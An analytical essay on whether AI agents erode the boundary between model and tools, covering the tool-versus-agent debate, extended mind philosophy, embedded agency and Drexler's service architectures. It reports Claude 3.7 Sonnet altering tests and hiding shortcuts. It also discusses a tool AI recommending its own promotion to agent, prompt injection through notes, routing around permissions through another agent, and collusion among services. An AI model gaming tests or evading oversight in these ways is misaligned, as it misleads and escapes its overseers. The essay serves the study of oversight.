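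AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows the value of acting. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which brought it to a professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never occurred in those records. Programs trained only on human games can also fail against strategies so poor that no person in the records used them.

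This part of the argument treats the system's own thinking as one more thing the system can act on. Gwern writes that there is "no hard Cartesian boundary between an algorithm & its environment", but many layers between the core of the algorithm and the most distant part of its surroundings. The system can do more as it models and controls more of these layers. In the repair of auth.ts, they would include the model's reasoning, its notes, the harness's summary of earlier steps, the shell and the file. A system that manages all of these for one purpose has less need for a fixed line between itself and its tools.

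Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, had made this point briefly before Karnofsky wrote. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found this vague and thought it failed to explain why powerful software could not run as a tool. Gwern's examples make Yudkowsky's argument concrete. Gwern also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a sophisticated search may start to manage itself, for instance by planning to acquire more computers before it continues. Karnofsky's first step, the calculation, would then itself include plans for action.

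However, much of the gain comes from choosing, which doesn't require permission to act. If a tool chose each temperature for the glue and a technician ran the test, they would still need only about ten tests, though each would take longer. A model that can only produce text can still choose which part of the input to concentrate on and how long to compute. AlphaGo needed to play far more games than anyone could approve one by one, but it played them on a simulated board. So the technical part gives a strong reason to expect control over thinking to move into the model, but a weaker reason to expect the system to need free access to the world.

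Karnofsky moved some way towards Gwern's view. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had previously assumed that the workings of such systems could generally be made transparent, but now thought this would be extremely hard. He did not dismiss the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

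### A plan that includes the planner

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gives a different reason in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more useful than any of the others. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." The plan might do this indirectly, such as by copying the AI's software into an agent or by ensuring that people keep consulting the tool and doing what it recommends.

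Commenters on the post objected that a tool is passive, so it should stop after doing the one finite thing it was asked to do. The reply was that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. Another objection is that a system able to find such a plan is already an agent. A participant in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, a discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's post, argued similarly that a planner good enough to steer events must be aiming at something, even if it has no means of acting.

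In that objection, "agent" means anything that searches effectively for ways to reach a goal, but Karnofsky's distinction depends on who carries out the plan. By Karnofsky's definition, a system can recommend its own promotion without doing anything to bring it about, and people can refuse. They can also restrict the search to plans that don't give the AI new powers. Armstrong raises the possibility that the system would deceive or manipulate people, but doesn't argue that it would. Without that argument, Armstrong's point is mainly about incentives, since anyone who refuses the recommended plan has to accept a worse one, while a competitor may adopt the recommended plan.

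The argument also gives little reason to think that the self-model boundary would blur. A system that recommends itself as a resource needs some representation of which resource it is, and that representation could be quite precise.

### Training for results

Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the book's online supplement, argues that developers cannot keep an AI a docile tool just by wishing to. Training selects whatever succeeds, and as it makes AIs more effective it tends to make them "more driven". Longer tasks in particular need more initiative. It also says that companies are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them.

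Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code or altering the tests. Some users reported that it hid the shortcuts in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked for this. Yudkowsky and Soares say this happened because training rewards cheating that the checks miss.

This is good evidence that training for results can produce behaviour nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence of drive, meaning a lasting goal that carries over between tasks, because a habit of taking shortcuts would look the same. The cheating also happened with ordinary tools and an ordinary harness. In the auth.ts example, a model with permission to edit the test file could make the tests pass by changing them. The line between the model and its editor was clear, but the model's permissions did not match what the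 user wanted.

### From acting alone to losing the boundary

Even if all these arguments are correct, it follows only that AI systems will act without a person's approval. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which is how independently an agent acts without human intervention, from the action space, which is the tools, permissions and other systems available to it. A company could leave an agent to repair failing tests overnight without supervision, with access to only a shell, an editor and one folder. The agent would be highly autonomous, but anyone could still list its tools.

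According to Gwern, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system was more like an agent, but its job was still to recommend videos.

The economic argument for removing checks is also much weaker when software does the checking than when people do. A person who approves every command slows the system down, but a written rule that blocks access to other folders takes almost no time to apply. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, reduces the person's role but keeps a classifier outside the model to check it.

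The conclusion that competition will blur the boundary follows only if each additional function the model takes over improves the product by more than its owner loses in ability to inspect, restrict or replace that function. Gwern's claim about layers supports the idea that taking over functions improves the product, but a model can control a layer through a clear interface, as Codex does with its shell. His essay doesn't estimate the owner's loss.

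*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) offers another possible premise, that true agency requires a system to contain its own goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. If customers needed agency in this sense, competition would push developers to build those functions into the system. But a customer who wants auth.ts fixed has no reason to care where self-regulation happens unless it affects the result.

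Sainburg and Weinreb make a more careful prediction in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*. They expect a drift towards learned control but allow for deliberate resistance, so the outcome depends partly on who has a reason to resist.

### Who has a reason to keep the boundary

Companies that deploy agents have several reasons to keep the boundary between a model and its tools. Sainburg and Weinreb point out that separating the model from the harness makes agents attractive to deploy, because developers can adjust many safety properties without retraining the model. Suppliers cater to this demand. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that commercial kits for building agents, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, combine the loop between model and tools with permissions, validation and human control. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of presenting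 tools to different agents. Such a standard is useful only if each tool remains distinct and has a known interface.

The existence of these features doesn't show how much customers use them. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists points for approval and cancellation in kits from Microsoft and OpenAI, but it treats general software of this kind as evidence of where a control could go, not of how fully anyone has developed one. A developer can use a kit with an approval step and set it to approve everything automatically.

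Security gives customers a stronger reason to use the controls. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) lists defence against prompt injection, limits on what tools can access and records of the agent's actions among the needs of any agent system. It also lists control of spending on model calls, which gives customers a direct financial reason to want a stopping rule outside the model. A company that removed these limits to save time would risk losses of its own.

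An auditor needs some of the same boundaries. A harness can record which command ran and which file changed. The model's explanation of why it took those actions is less reliable because, as Sainburg and Weinreb warn, its written reasoning may be a plausible story composed afterward. Audits therefore give companies more reason to keep a record of actions and limits on authority than to keep any particular division of decision-making between model and harness. A company could move planning and error recovery into the model and still give its auditor a complete list of actions.

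The law could strengthen these incentives. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that regulators should concentrate on access controls, data boundaries and permissions, because these govern what an agent does to the outside world. A company under such rules would need limits it could show a regulator. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests measuring agency from a model's internal activity, then capping it or charging higher insurance premiums for more of it. That would discourage autonomy but might do little to preserve the boundary between model and tools, since it measures activity inside the model. The proposal also depends on the hypothesis that agency can be measured this way.

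People disagree about whether companies are free in how they respond to these incentives. Many describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slow down but each gains by racing whatever the others do. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, strongly rejects this description in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. If he is right, companies can't blame their rivals for every boundary they give up, though they may still give boundaries up because they want a faster or more capable product.

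Competition is therefore likely to affect some functions more than others. A company has little reason to keep a handwritten rule for retrying failed commands if a trained model does it better, and few customers would ask for the rule back. A bank that lets an agent make payments has good reason to keep a spending cap outside the model, because the cap is easy to apply and the bank would bear much of the loss without it. Companies have the least incentive to keep a limit when the harm falls on people other than the seller and the customer. A company can then profit from dropping the limit unless liability or regulation makes it bear the cost.

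## The view that there was never a clear boundary to lose

The arguments about merging and about competition both start from the premise that a boundary exists now and might disappear. Some philosophers and AI researchers reject that premise. They think the line between a thinker and its tools has always depended on how someone chose to describe the system, so an agent that blurs the line loses nothing. They argue from how people use notebooks and other aids, from the fact that every real agent is a physical part of its surroundings, and from the definition of agency.

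### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) begin *The Extended Mind* with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant rotates the image as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button performs the same operation outside the skull, and excluding it for that reason would assume that the skull matters, which is the point in dispute.

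In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls the general rule the parity principle. If something outside the head does what we would readily accept as thinking had it happened inside, then it is part of the thinking while it does so.

The best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook guides his actions as her memory guides hers. A common objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street after looking. Clark answers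 that we could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. In both cases the extra belief makes the explanation longer without improving it.

Clark and Chalmers do not count everything a person consults as part of the mind. They point to four features of Otto's case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents are relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
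- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

They consider the last feature debatable. Clark concludes that a book in his home library would not qualify, and that mobile access to Google would not meet the condition of automatic acceptance.

Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and argue that she still has beliefs as long as she can retrieve them without a struggle. By their argument, the narrow text channel between a model and its harness, which Sainburg and Weinreb consider a handicap, would not by itself make the harness separate from the thinker. Clark and Chalmers also extend the self, regarding Otto as a combination of a biological organism and external resources. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could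 sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

### The pencil objection

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which infers that an object is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. Neurons interact closely with the muscles they control without being part of those muscles. Aizawa's 2010 post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* repeats their earlier example of a thermostat, in which a metal strip controls a heater by expanding, but the expansion happens only in the strip.

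If interaction doesn't make something part of a mind, some other property must. Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking consists of certain kinds of causal process involving states with "nonderived content", which is meaning that doesn't come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, whereas nobody had to agree on what a pattern in Inga's brain means. Adams and Aizawa add that brains process information by different principles than notebooks and other devices do. They concede that psychology has no established theory of what counts as cognitive.

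Clark thinks the question about the pencil is badly formed, since a single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either. Aizawa replies that the original objection was about processes, and that it makes sense to call the left hemisphere of a brain cognitive. To answer the objection about meaning, Clark imagines Martians who store images of printed words in their heads and read them back later. He says we would surely call that memory, even though the words get their meanings from convention. Adams and Aizawa respond to a similar example, a mental image of overlapping circles that stand for sets. They say that circles on paper may get their meaning from convention while the mental image gets its meaning in some other way.

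The objection defeats any argument that relies on close interaction alone. Clark and Chalmers also argue that the notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, so their argument survives if playing that role is enough to make something a memory. Neither side has an independent way to settle whether it is enough. Adams and Aizawa's alternative test is whether something has meaning of its own, rather than by convention. The text in an agent's notes has conventional meaning, but it is disputed whether anything inside a language model passes the test. Until that dispute is resolved, we can't use the test to classify even the model itself as thinking.

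Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, explain the difference between a part of a system and something the system needs by comparing a car's motor with its fuel. The motor is part of what makes it a car, while the fuel only helps it run. They think this difference matters in philosophy but very little in cognitive science. It also matters very little in much of engineering. ReTool's model solved far fewer problems without its code interpreter. We would expect that result whether the interpreter was part of the system or just something it needed.

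### When an agent's notes count as memory

Van Duijn and colleagues compare the storage in an agent's harness with Otto's notebook. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of harness design, similarly concludes that intelligence is no longer located in the model alone once outside structures do much of the remembering and coordinating. *The Library Theorem* (2026) makes the bolder claim that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, not a model with a tool, but only if the system consults the files instead of bypassing them.

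Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, try to make Clark and Chalmers' conditions measurable. A memory store running inside the agent's process responds in about 100 microseconds, and one reached over a network takes about 110 milliseconds. A reasoning step takes about a second. They argue that a store fast enough to consult at every step is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory, and that it becomes part of it if the agent's loop actually consults it.

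One experiment tested whether speed matters by giving harness code a fixed amount of time per turn to check the memory store before each action and stop the agent from repeating itself. With the fast store, none of 12 actions was redundant, but with an added delay of 110 milliseconds, an average of 7.2 were. That delay was too long for even one check to finish in time, so the result mainly confirms that a memory store doesn't help when there is no time to read it. In a separate test, with room for only a short history, agents without a store recalled none of five facts from earlier in a conversation, while agents with one recalled an average of 3.6 to 4.8, depending on the model.

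Those agents wrote up to 17 items to the store but read from it only once per run, so Khan and Lipizzi don't claim that this store was part of the agents' working memory. They make that claim for the check against repeated actions, because the harness consults the store before every action and acts on the answer. If they are right, a rule outside the model makes the store part of the agent's memory. The capability boundary then widens because control stays with the harness. Khan and Lipizzi also accept that no measurement of speed or reliability can answer Adams and Aizawa. They claim only that the store has the same function as working memory, as engineers already use that term.

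By the philosophical criteria, the AI agents most closely joined to their tools are those that accept their notes automatically, which also makes them among the easiest to hijack. Otto rarely faces a comparable risk. Clark and Chalmers ask whether he would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, but do not give a definite answer. For a language-model agent, such an entry would be a route for prompt injection. A developer can make the agent more secure by having it question what it reads, but this also makes its notes less like Otto's.

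### Agents made of the same parts as their world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, start from the theory of ideal agents. Their character Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through a screen, affects it only through a controller and can hold the whole game in his mind. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is in the same position. Write $a_t$ for its action at step $t$, $o_t$ for what it then observes and $r_t$ for the reward it receives. If $h_t$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$, then in the simplest version

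$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad (o_t, r_t) = \mu(h_t, a_t).$$

The agent is the function $\pi$ and the environment is the function $\mu$. They interact only through the actions the agent sends and the observations and rewards it receives. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it assigns some probability to every environment a computer could simulate and chooses actions with high expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it is in effect made of a more powerful kind of material than the world it acts on.

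Emmy acts in the real world. Her environment contains her, so she is smaller than it and can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, so both she and other things can change her parts. She also has no well-defined channels for input and output. If the environment contains a second Emmy who runs the same program and has had the same experiences, then whether Emmy controls one action or two depends on where she draws the line around "herself".

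Losing the boundary causes trouble even in a simple choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. A program that can read its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to might prove the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". It then takes the $5. The statement is true because the program never takes the $10, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. Löb's theorem guarantees that some programs of this kind will find such a proof if they search long enough. Alexei can't make this mistake because he can treat his own choice as an input from outside the game.

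Demski and Garrabrant present the missing boundary as an open problem, because existing theories of rational choice depend on a separation that no physical agent has. Their argument applies to every physical agent, however weak, even a thermostat, which is made of the same matter as its room. It therefore gives little support to the claim that *more capable* systems must blur the line, although embeddedness probably matters more in practice once an agent can understand and alter the machinery it runs on.

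Engineers can also create channels that nature doesn't supply. A programmer can state exactly what a short script takes in and prints, even though the laptop running it contains only changing voltages and gives off heat and radio noise. Hardware and software designers work to make that description accurate in normal use. It fails when something else leaks out, as when an attacker infers a secret key from a chip's power consumption. Embedded systems can therefore have clear channels, but somebody has to build them and look for leaks.

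### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even the question of whether something is an agent has no answer until an observer makes a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They take four properties from earlier work on agency and try to show that each depends on one of these choices.

| Property | What the observer has to choose | Example |
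|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system is distinct from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings |
| Source of action: the system causes its own actions | Which variables to include in a causal model | One set of variables identifies an agent and another finds none |
| Normativity: the system has goals | What separates a meaningful goal from a trivial one | A broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of setting 20°C |
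| Adaptivity: the system adjusts its behaviour to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, yet the rule never changes |

The stick example comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. Abel and colleagues also cite Jiang (2019), who considers a learning program built on a neural network. An observer could draw the program's boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. Jiang proved that important quantities, including the best policy, can change with that choice.

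Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, so it could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They look instead at how a system processes information. Some systems react without memory, some have an internal state that lets past inputs affect the response, and some also change their own rules as a result of their activity. They think agency requires this last ability, but they don't claim that it is sufficient.

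A defender of frames could reply that speed is also relative to a frame and physicists still measure it objectively. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but physics supplies an exact rule for converting one into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency, and they acknowledge that they give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. They call the observer's choices arbitrary. That seems too strong, because they also suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour, and some frames would do that much better than others.

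### One notebook, two boundaries

A small example makes the dependence on boundaries exact. Take a model with no memory of its own that can read and write in a notebook. At step $t$ it receives a message $x_t$ from outside and reads the notebook's contents $n_t$. It then sends a reply $a_t$ and writes an entry $w_t$. The model is a fixed function $f$, and $u$ is the rule by which the notebook adds an entry:

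$$(a_t, w_t) = f(x_t, n_t), \qquad n_{t+1} = u(n_t, w_t).$$

The part of $f$ that produces the reply is $f_a$, and the part that produces the entry is $f_w$. An observer can draw the boundary in two places.

| | Line around the model | Line around the model and notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | $(x_t, n_t)$ | $x_t$ |
| Internal state | None | $n_t$ |
| Action | $(a_t, w_t)$ | $a_t$ |
| Policy | $(a_t, w_t) = f(x_t, n_t)$ | $a_t = f_a(x_t, n_t)$, with the state updated by $n_{t+1} = u(n_t, f_w(x_t, n_t))$ |
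| Does it have memory? | No | Yes |

Suppose the notebook starts blank and the message at step 1 is "The key is red." The model replies "Noted" and writes "key: red" in the notebook. At step 2 the message is "What colour is the key?" and the model reads the notebook and replies "Red". In another run, the message at step 1 is "The key is blue," and the model's reply at step 2 is "Blue".

If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the observations at step 2 differ between the runs, because one includes "key: red" and the other "key: blue". A function without memory can give different replies to different observations. If we draw the boundary around the model and notebook, the observation at step 2 is the same question in both runs, so the replies can differ only if the system has a memory and kept something from step 1.

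Both descriptions use the same $f$ and $u$, so the same starting notebook and messages produce the same replies at every step under either one. If the outside world responds to those replies, its next messages will match too. No test based only on messages and replies could establish which line is correct.

The same example is a problem for the objection from Kagan and colleagues. Whether past inputs can affect a response through an internal state depends on whether the notebook is internal, so anyone applying their hierarchy must first decide where the boundary lies. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries become fuzzy when one information-processing system sits inside another.

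But which line is more useful depends on the purpose. A customer who buys the model without the notebook gets a system that can't answer the question about the key, so the narrow line is better for describing that purchase. The wide line is better for predicting what the working product will do over a long conversation. If two models share one notebook, the wide lines around them overlap, and the question of whose memory it is may have no single answer, although it is still clear which model wrote each entry.

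### What tools do to the body's map

Evidence from animals and people bears on whether a tool can become part of a system's representation of itself. The classic experiment appears in *Coding of Modified Body Schema during Tool Use by Macaque Postcentral Neurones* (1996). Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura trained macaques to pull in distant food with a rake and recorded from neurons that respond both to touch on the hand and to the sight of objects near it. While the monkeys used the rake, the area in which a visible object could trigger these neurons expanded to cover the rake or the space within its reach. Iriki and colleagues suggested that the brain had added the rake to its map of the hand.

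*Tool-Use Induces Morphological Updating of the Body Schema* (Cardinali and colleagues, 2009) reports a related effect in people. After using a mechanical grabber, participants reached with their empty hand as if their arm had grown longer. They also judged touches on the elbow and fingertip to be farther apart than before.

Researchers dispute what such results mean. A monkey with a rake also attends to the food's location and prepares to move towards it, and either could change how neurons respond to objects there. Holmes (2012), in *Does Tool Use Extend Peripersonal Space?*, reanalysed experiments in which people used tools while responding to touches and lights. He concluded that tool use does not literally extend the space the brain treats as near the hand, but he also found that the effects were small and the experiments statistically weak.

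Newen and Gallagher accept the stronger reading for a blind person with a white cane. They say that during navigation the brain processes the arm and cane together as part of the person. They also report on the feelSpace belt, which has 30 small motors around the waist and vibrates whichever one points north. After seven weeks of training, eight of nine sighted wearers reported a new sense of space. That is a striking change from a simple device, but the evidence is self-reported and the group was very small.

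None of this requires a person to lose track of which part is the tool. A cane user can hand the cane to a friend or notice that it has cracked. People can also tell their hands from their feet while regarding both as their own, so something can be part of the body's map and still be distinct within it. Practice may even sharpen the distinction. *Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations of Hands and Tools* (Schone et al., 2021) compared brain scans of experienced London litter pickers and novices as they watched videos of hands and grabbers. The experts' brains represented the grabber as less like a hand than the novices' brains did. The study was small and measured responses to watching, which may differ from responses to using the tool.

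For AI systems, this suggests treating skill with a tool as separate from knowing which part is the tool. A model could learn to predict exactly what a shell will do and still keep an accurate record of which text came from the shell. Sensation from skin and muscles helps people distinguish the hand from the rake, but a language model has no such help. It gets its own text and the shell's in one stream, so an accurate record would have to come from training or from the harness.

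### Lines that people draw and enforce

Even if the whole argument from frames is right and the boundary between an agent and its tools is a convention, that boundary can still be clear and useful. The boundary between two farms is also a convention, since nothing in the soil marks it and a surveyor could have put it ten metres further east. A farmer can still build a fence along it, and a court can still decide who pays when a cow gets through.

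A developer could do the same with the notebook by adding a filter $\phi$ that removes passwords from whatever the model writes, so that $n_{t+1} = u(n_t, \phi(w_t))$. The filter removes the same passwords wherever the line goes, but it restricts an action if the line is around the model alone, and restricts what the system can remember if the line also includes the notebook.

Where people draw the line matters more for the wording of a rule. A company might promise to log everything its agent does to the outside world but exempt the agent's internal processing. If the notebook counts as outside, every entry goes into the log. If the company later decides that the notebook is part of the agent, the entries disappear from the log without any change to the software. Rules that name components, such as "log every write to this file", are much harder to evade in this way than rules about "the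 agent".

A boundary also works only if the agent has no way around it. Demski and Garrabrant's point about missing channels gives engineers a practical reason to look for routes that their diagram omits. An agent that lacks permission to send email might leave instructions in a file that another agent reads and acts on. The rule about email would still be in force, but it would no longer restrict the first agent very much.

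Even if the boundary between an AI system and its tools is a matter of convention, a developer can still lose the ability to read and filter what the system records. Suppose a developer replaces the notebook with a hidden state inside the model that carries the same information from step to step. The messages and replies could stay exactly the same, and an observer who had always counted the notebook as part of the system would see no difference in its behaviour. But the developer would no longer have a written entry to read, and the password filter would have nothing to act on.

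## The view that boundaries can be designed and kept

A developer who keeps the notebook in readable text may worry about falling behind a rival who replaces it with a hidden state. Defenders of designed boundaries answer that great ability can come from separate parts, each with a clear job and a known interface. Some programs built this way already outperform people at narrow tasks, but it is much harder to show that the approach could produce a system better than people at most tasks.

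### Superhuman programs with clear parts

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays far better than any person. Handwritten search code decides which moves to examine and for how long, using a small neural network's scores for the positions the search reaches. In Sainburg and Weinreb's terms, control is almost entirely exogenous. The program can also look up endgames in a table of solved positions, and the boundary between the program and the table is easy to identify.

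AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a similar division. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and finding that structure in a laboratory can take months or years. In DeepMind's 2021 version, ordinary software searches databases for related proteins, and a neural network then predicts the structure from the results. The network cannot start another search. Its predictions often come close to laboratory accuracy, which no person could match by studying the sequence.

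These programs are better counterexamples than a pocket calculator because each combines a trained network with outside software and data, as an agent does. They also show that a learned part can contribute to superhuman performance without controlling how it is used.

But the designers of Stockfish and AlphaFold could settle in advance most of what an agent has to work out as it goes. Stockfish always receives a legal position, and the rules of chess define a win. AlphaFold always runs its searches before its prediction. A programmer repairing auth.ts, however, may not know which file contains the fault, or even whether the test itself is wrong. The examples therefore don't show whether a fixed division of work can succeed when nobody knows the structure of the task beforehand. A large collection of such programs wouldn't be enough by itself either, because someone would still have to turn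 a vague request into a suitable input and choose which program to run.

### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that AI systems could do this work too, as further services. A service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a document. Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is his name for a growing collection of services, including some that interpret requests, coordinate other services and develop new ones. "Comprehensive" has the same scope as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the collection can't do something, a development service can add what is missing.

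His argument for expecting this begins with AI research. If advances in AI let people automate human tasks bit by bit, they will also let them automate the tasks involved in that research. People can then use better tools to build still better ones, so progress can lead to further progress without any single program rewriting itself.

Drexler separates the system that develops a product from the product. A translation service doesn't need the machinery for building AI, so developers can keep the service fixed and test it thoroughly before release. They can also pool data from many copies. A thousand self-driving cars that send their data to one training centre collect experience a thousand times faster than one car does.

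Translation also shows how a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow task. A superhuman translator might benefit from knowing philosophy, geophysics and engineering, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler expects strong optimisation to keep it to that job, since a developer who rewards both quality and low cost penalises computation spent on anything else.

He argues that a unified agent adds little, because an agent able to do everything would need the same functions inside it, including some equivalent of an entire research and development process. Combining them in one agent hides the complexity without reducing it. He also argues that separate services let developers use one system to test or criticise another, and that people can specify what they want from a particular service more easily than they can write down every human goal for one powerful agent.

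Language models have weakened the argument about complexity. One network can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, so developers get many abilities together without designing each part. A company can still give that network a narrow role. It can run one copy as a translator without any tools and another as a programmer with access to a single folder. The boundary then lies around the role, and it is only as firm as the role's permissions and limits.

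Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, credits Drexler with foreseeing before ChatGPT that the first truly powerful AI would arrive as many interacting services. This describes some current products fairly well, though the services often share one general model. Drexler argued that unified agents are unnecessary, but he also wrote that CAIS would make them easier to build and that someone probably would build them unless others actively prevented it.

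### Can people stay in charge without slowing the work?

Gwern's objection that human approval slows a system down also applies to services. Drexler replies by distinguishing three roles for people in automated research. They can *participate* by performing some steps, *guide* it by setting objectives and judging results, or *monitor* it by watching for signs of danger. Only participation puts a person inside the loop. If an automated laboratory tests a thousand new training methods overnight, a researcher can choose the aim in the evening and read the results in the morning without delaying any test.

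This works best for basic research, where a failed experiment affects little outside the computer. Drexler treats real-world applications separately and expects many of them to need extensive human involvement. Monitoring also has to be quick enough to stop an action, because reading the log in the morning doesn't undo a payment that an agent made at midnight.

Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions in the world from strategic ones. He accepts that competition will push people to give AI systems direct control where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and a system that can decide well can also offer people good options. He cites American nuclear planning as an example of combining the two. People have revised the strategy over decades, but it provides for an overwhelming response at very short notice.

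However, overseers may come to defer to the system. Drexler notes that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". The leader would keep the authority to decide, but much of the control would pass to whatever wrote the menu. If the leader also stopped reading the options carefully, the formal boundary of authority would still be clear but would do almost nothing to keep the leader in control.

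Drexler suggests having AI systems criticise one another's proposals and predict what people would object to, so that people can focus their limited attention where it matters. These aids help an overseer who is still trying to check the proposals, but an organisation would need another way to find out whether the overseer is still trying. Airport security services, for example, insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. A company could slip a few plainly bad plans in among the proposals its managers review and count how many they approve.

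### Organisations as the precedent

An agent needs at least a goal, some knowledge of its situation, a way to plan and a means of acting. A person has all four, but organisations often divide them among different people, and designers could divide them among different AI systems.

| Function | Building a bridge | A possible AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A city council decides where it wants a crossing and what it will spend | People write the objective and set the budget |
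| Knowledge of the situation | Surveyors study the river and the ground | Models analyse records and measurements |
| Planning | Engineering firms submit rival designs | Several models propose plans and criticise them |
| Action | Contractors build the approved design | Agents with limited tools carry out particular steps |

The engineers don't need to share the council's goal. An engineer can design a good bridge even if she thinks it's in the wrong place. This suggests that a planner can be capable without having the goal its plan serves. Developers may still not know how to train a strong planner without also giving it tendencies that distort its plans.

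Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) calls such arrangements "agency architectures". Competing models generate plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and monitoring leads to revisions. He points out that people sent spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understood everything involved. He now describes intelligence as a resource rather than an entity, and says that practice has moved toward his view because systems with many components have become dominant.

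Drexler accepts that a system pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, but he denies that high ability requires such a goal. A task with a deadline and a budget eventually ends, and it rewards using fewer resources. These constraints limit what a system could gain by seeking power, but they don't ensure that it uses acceptable methods. For example, passing a set of tests is a bounded task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did it by altering the tests.

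A more serious objection is that assembled services may behave as one agent. Suppose a shop connects separate services to predict demand, set prices, write advertisements, and allocate the budget to whatever raised profits last month. Each service has a limited task, but together they keep selecting for profit. After a year they might be aiming most of the advertisements at people who can't control their spending, even though nobody gave any component that goal. Human organisations can drift in the same way, so the precedent they set counts against the proposal as well as for it.

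Drexler raised this possibility himself in 2019, when he wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and called for research into how to avoid unplanned agent-like behaviour among connected services. He is more confident about deliberate collusion. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that the roles of competing planners, critics and monitors disrupt cooperation towards an improper goal, so the whole system can be trustworthy even if some components aren't.

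How much this helps depends on whether the components fail independently. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same plan only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they could all miss it up to 10% of the time. Drexler calls for diverse systems, but a company can save money by using one model in every role. No single step taken by the shop's services looks wrong, so even diverse reviewers might approve every step, and someone would have to monitor the combined effect.

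### Moving work out of the model

Today's agents offer some practical support for dividing up the work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* argues that many of the largest recent gains in reliability came from changes outside the model, particularly moving memory, skills and rules of interaction into structures that people can inspect and reuse.

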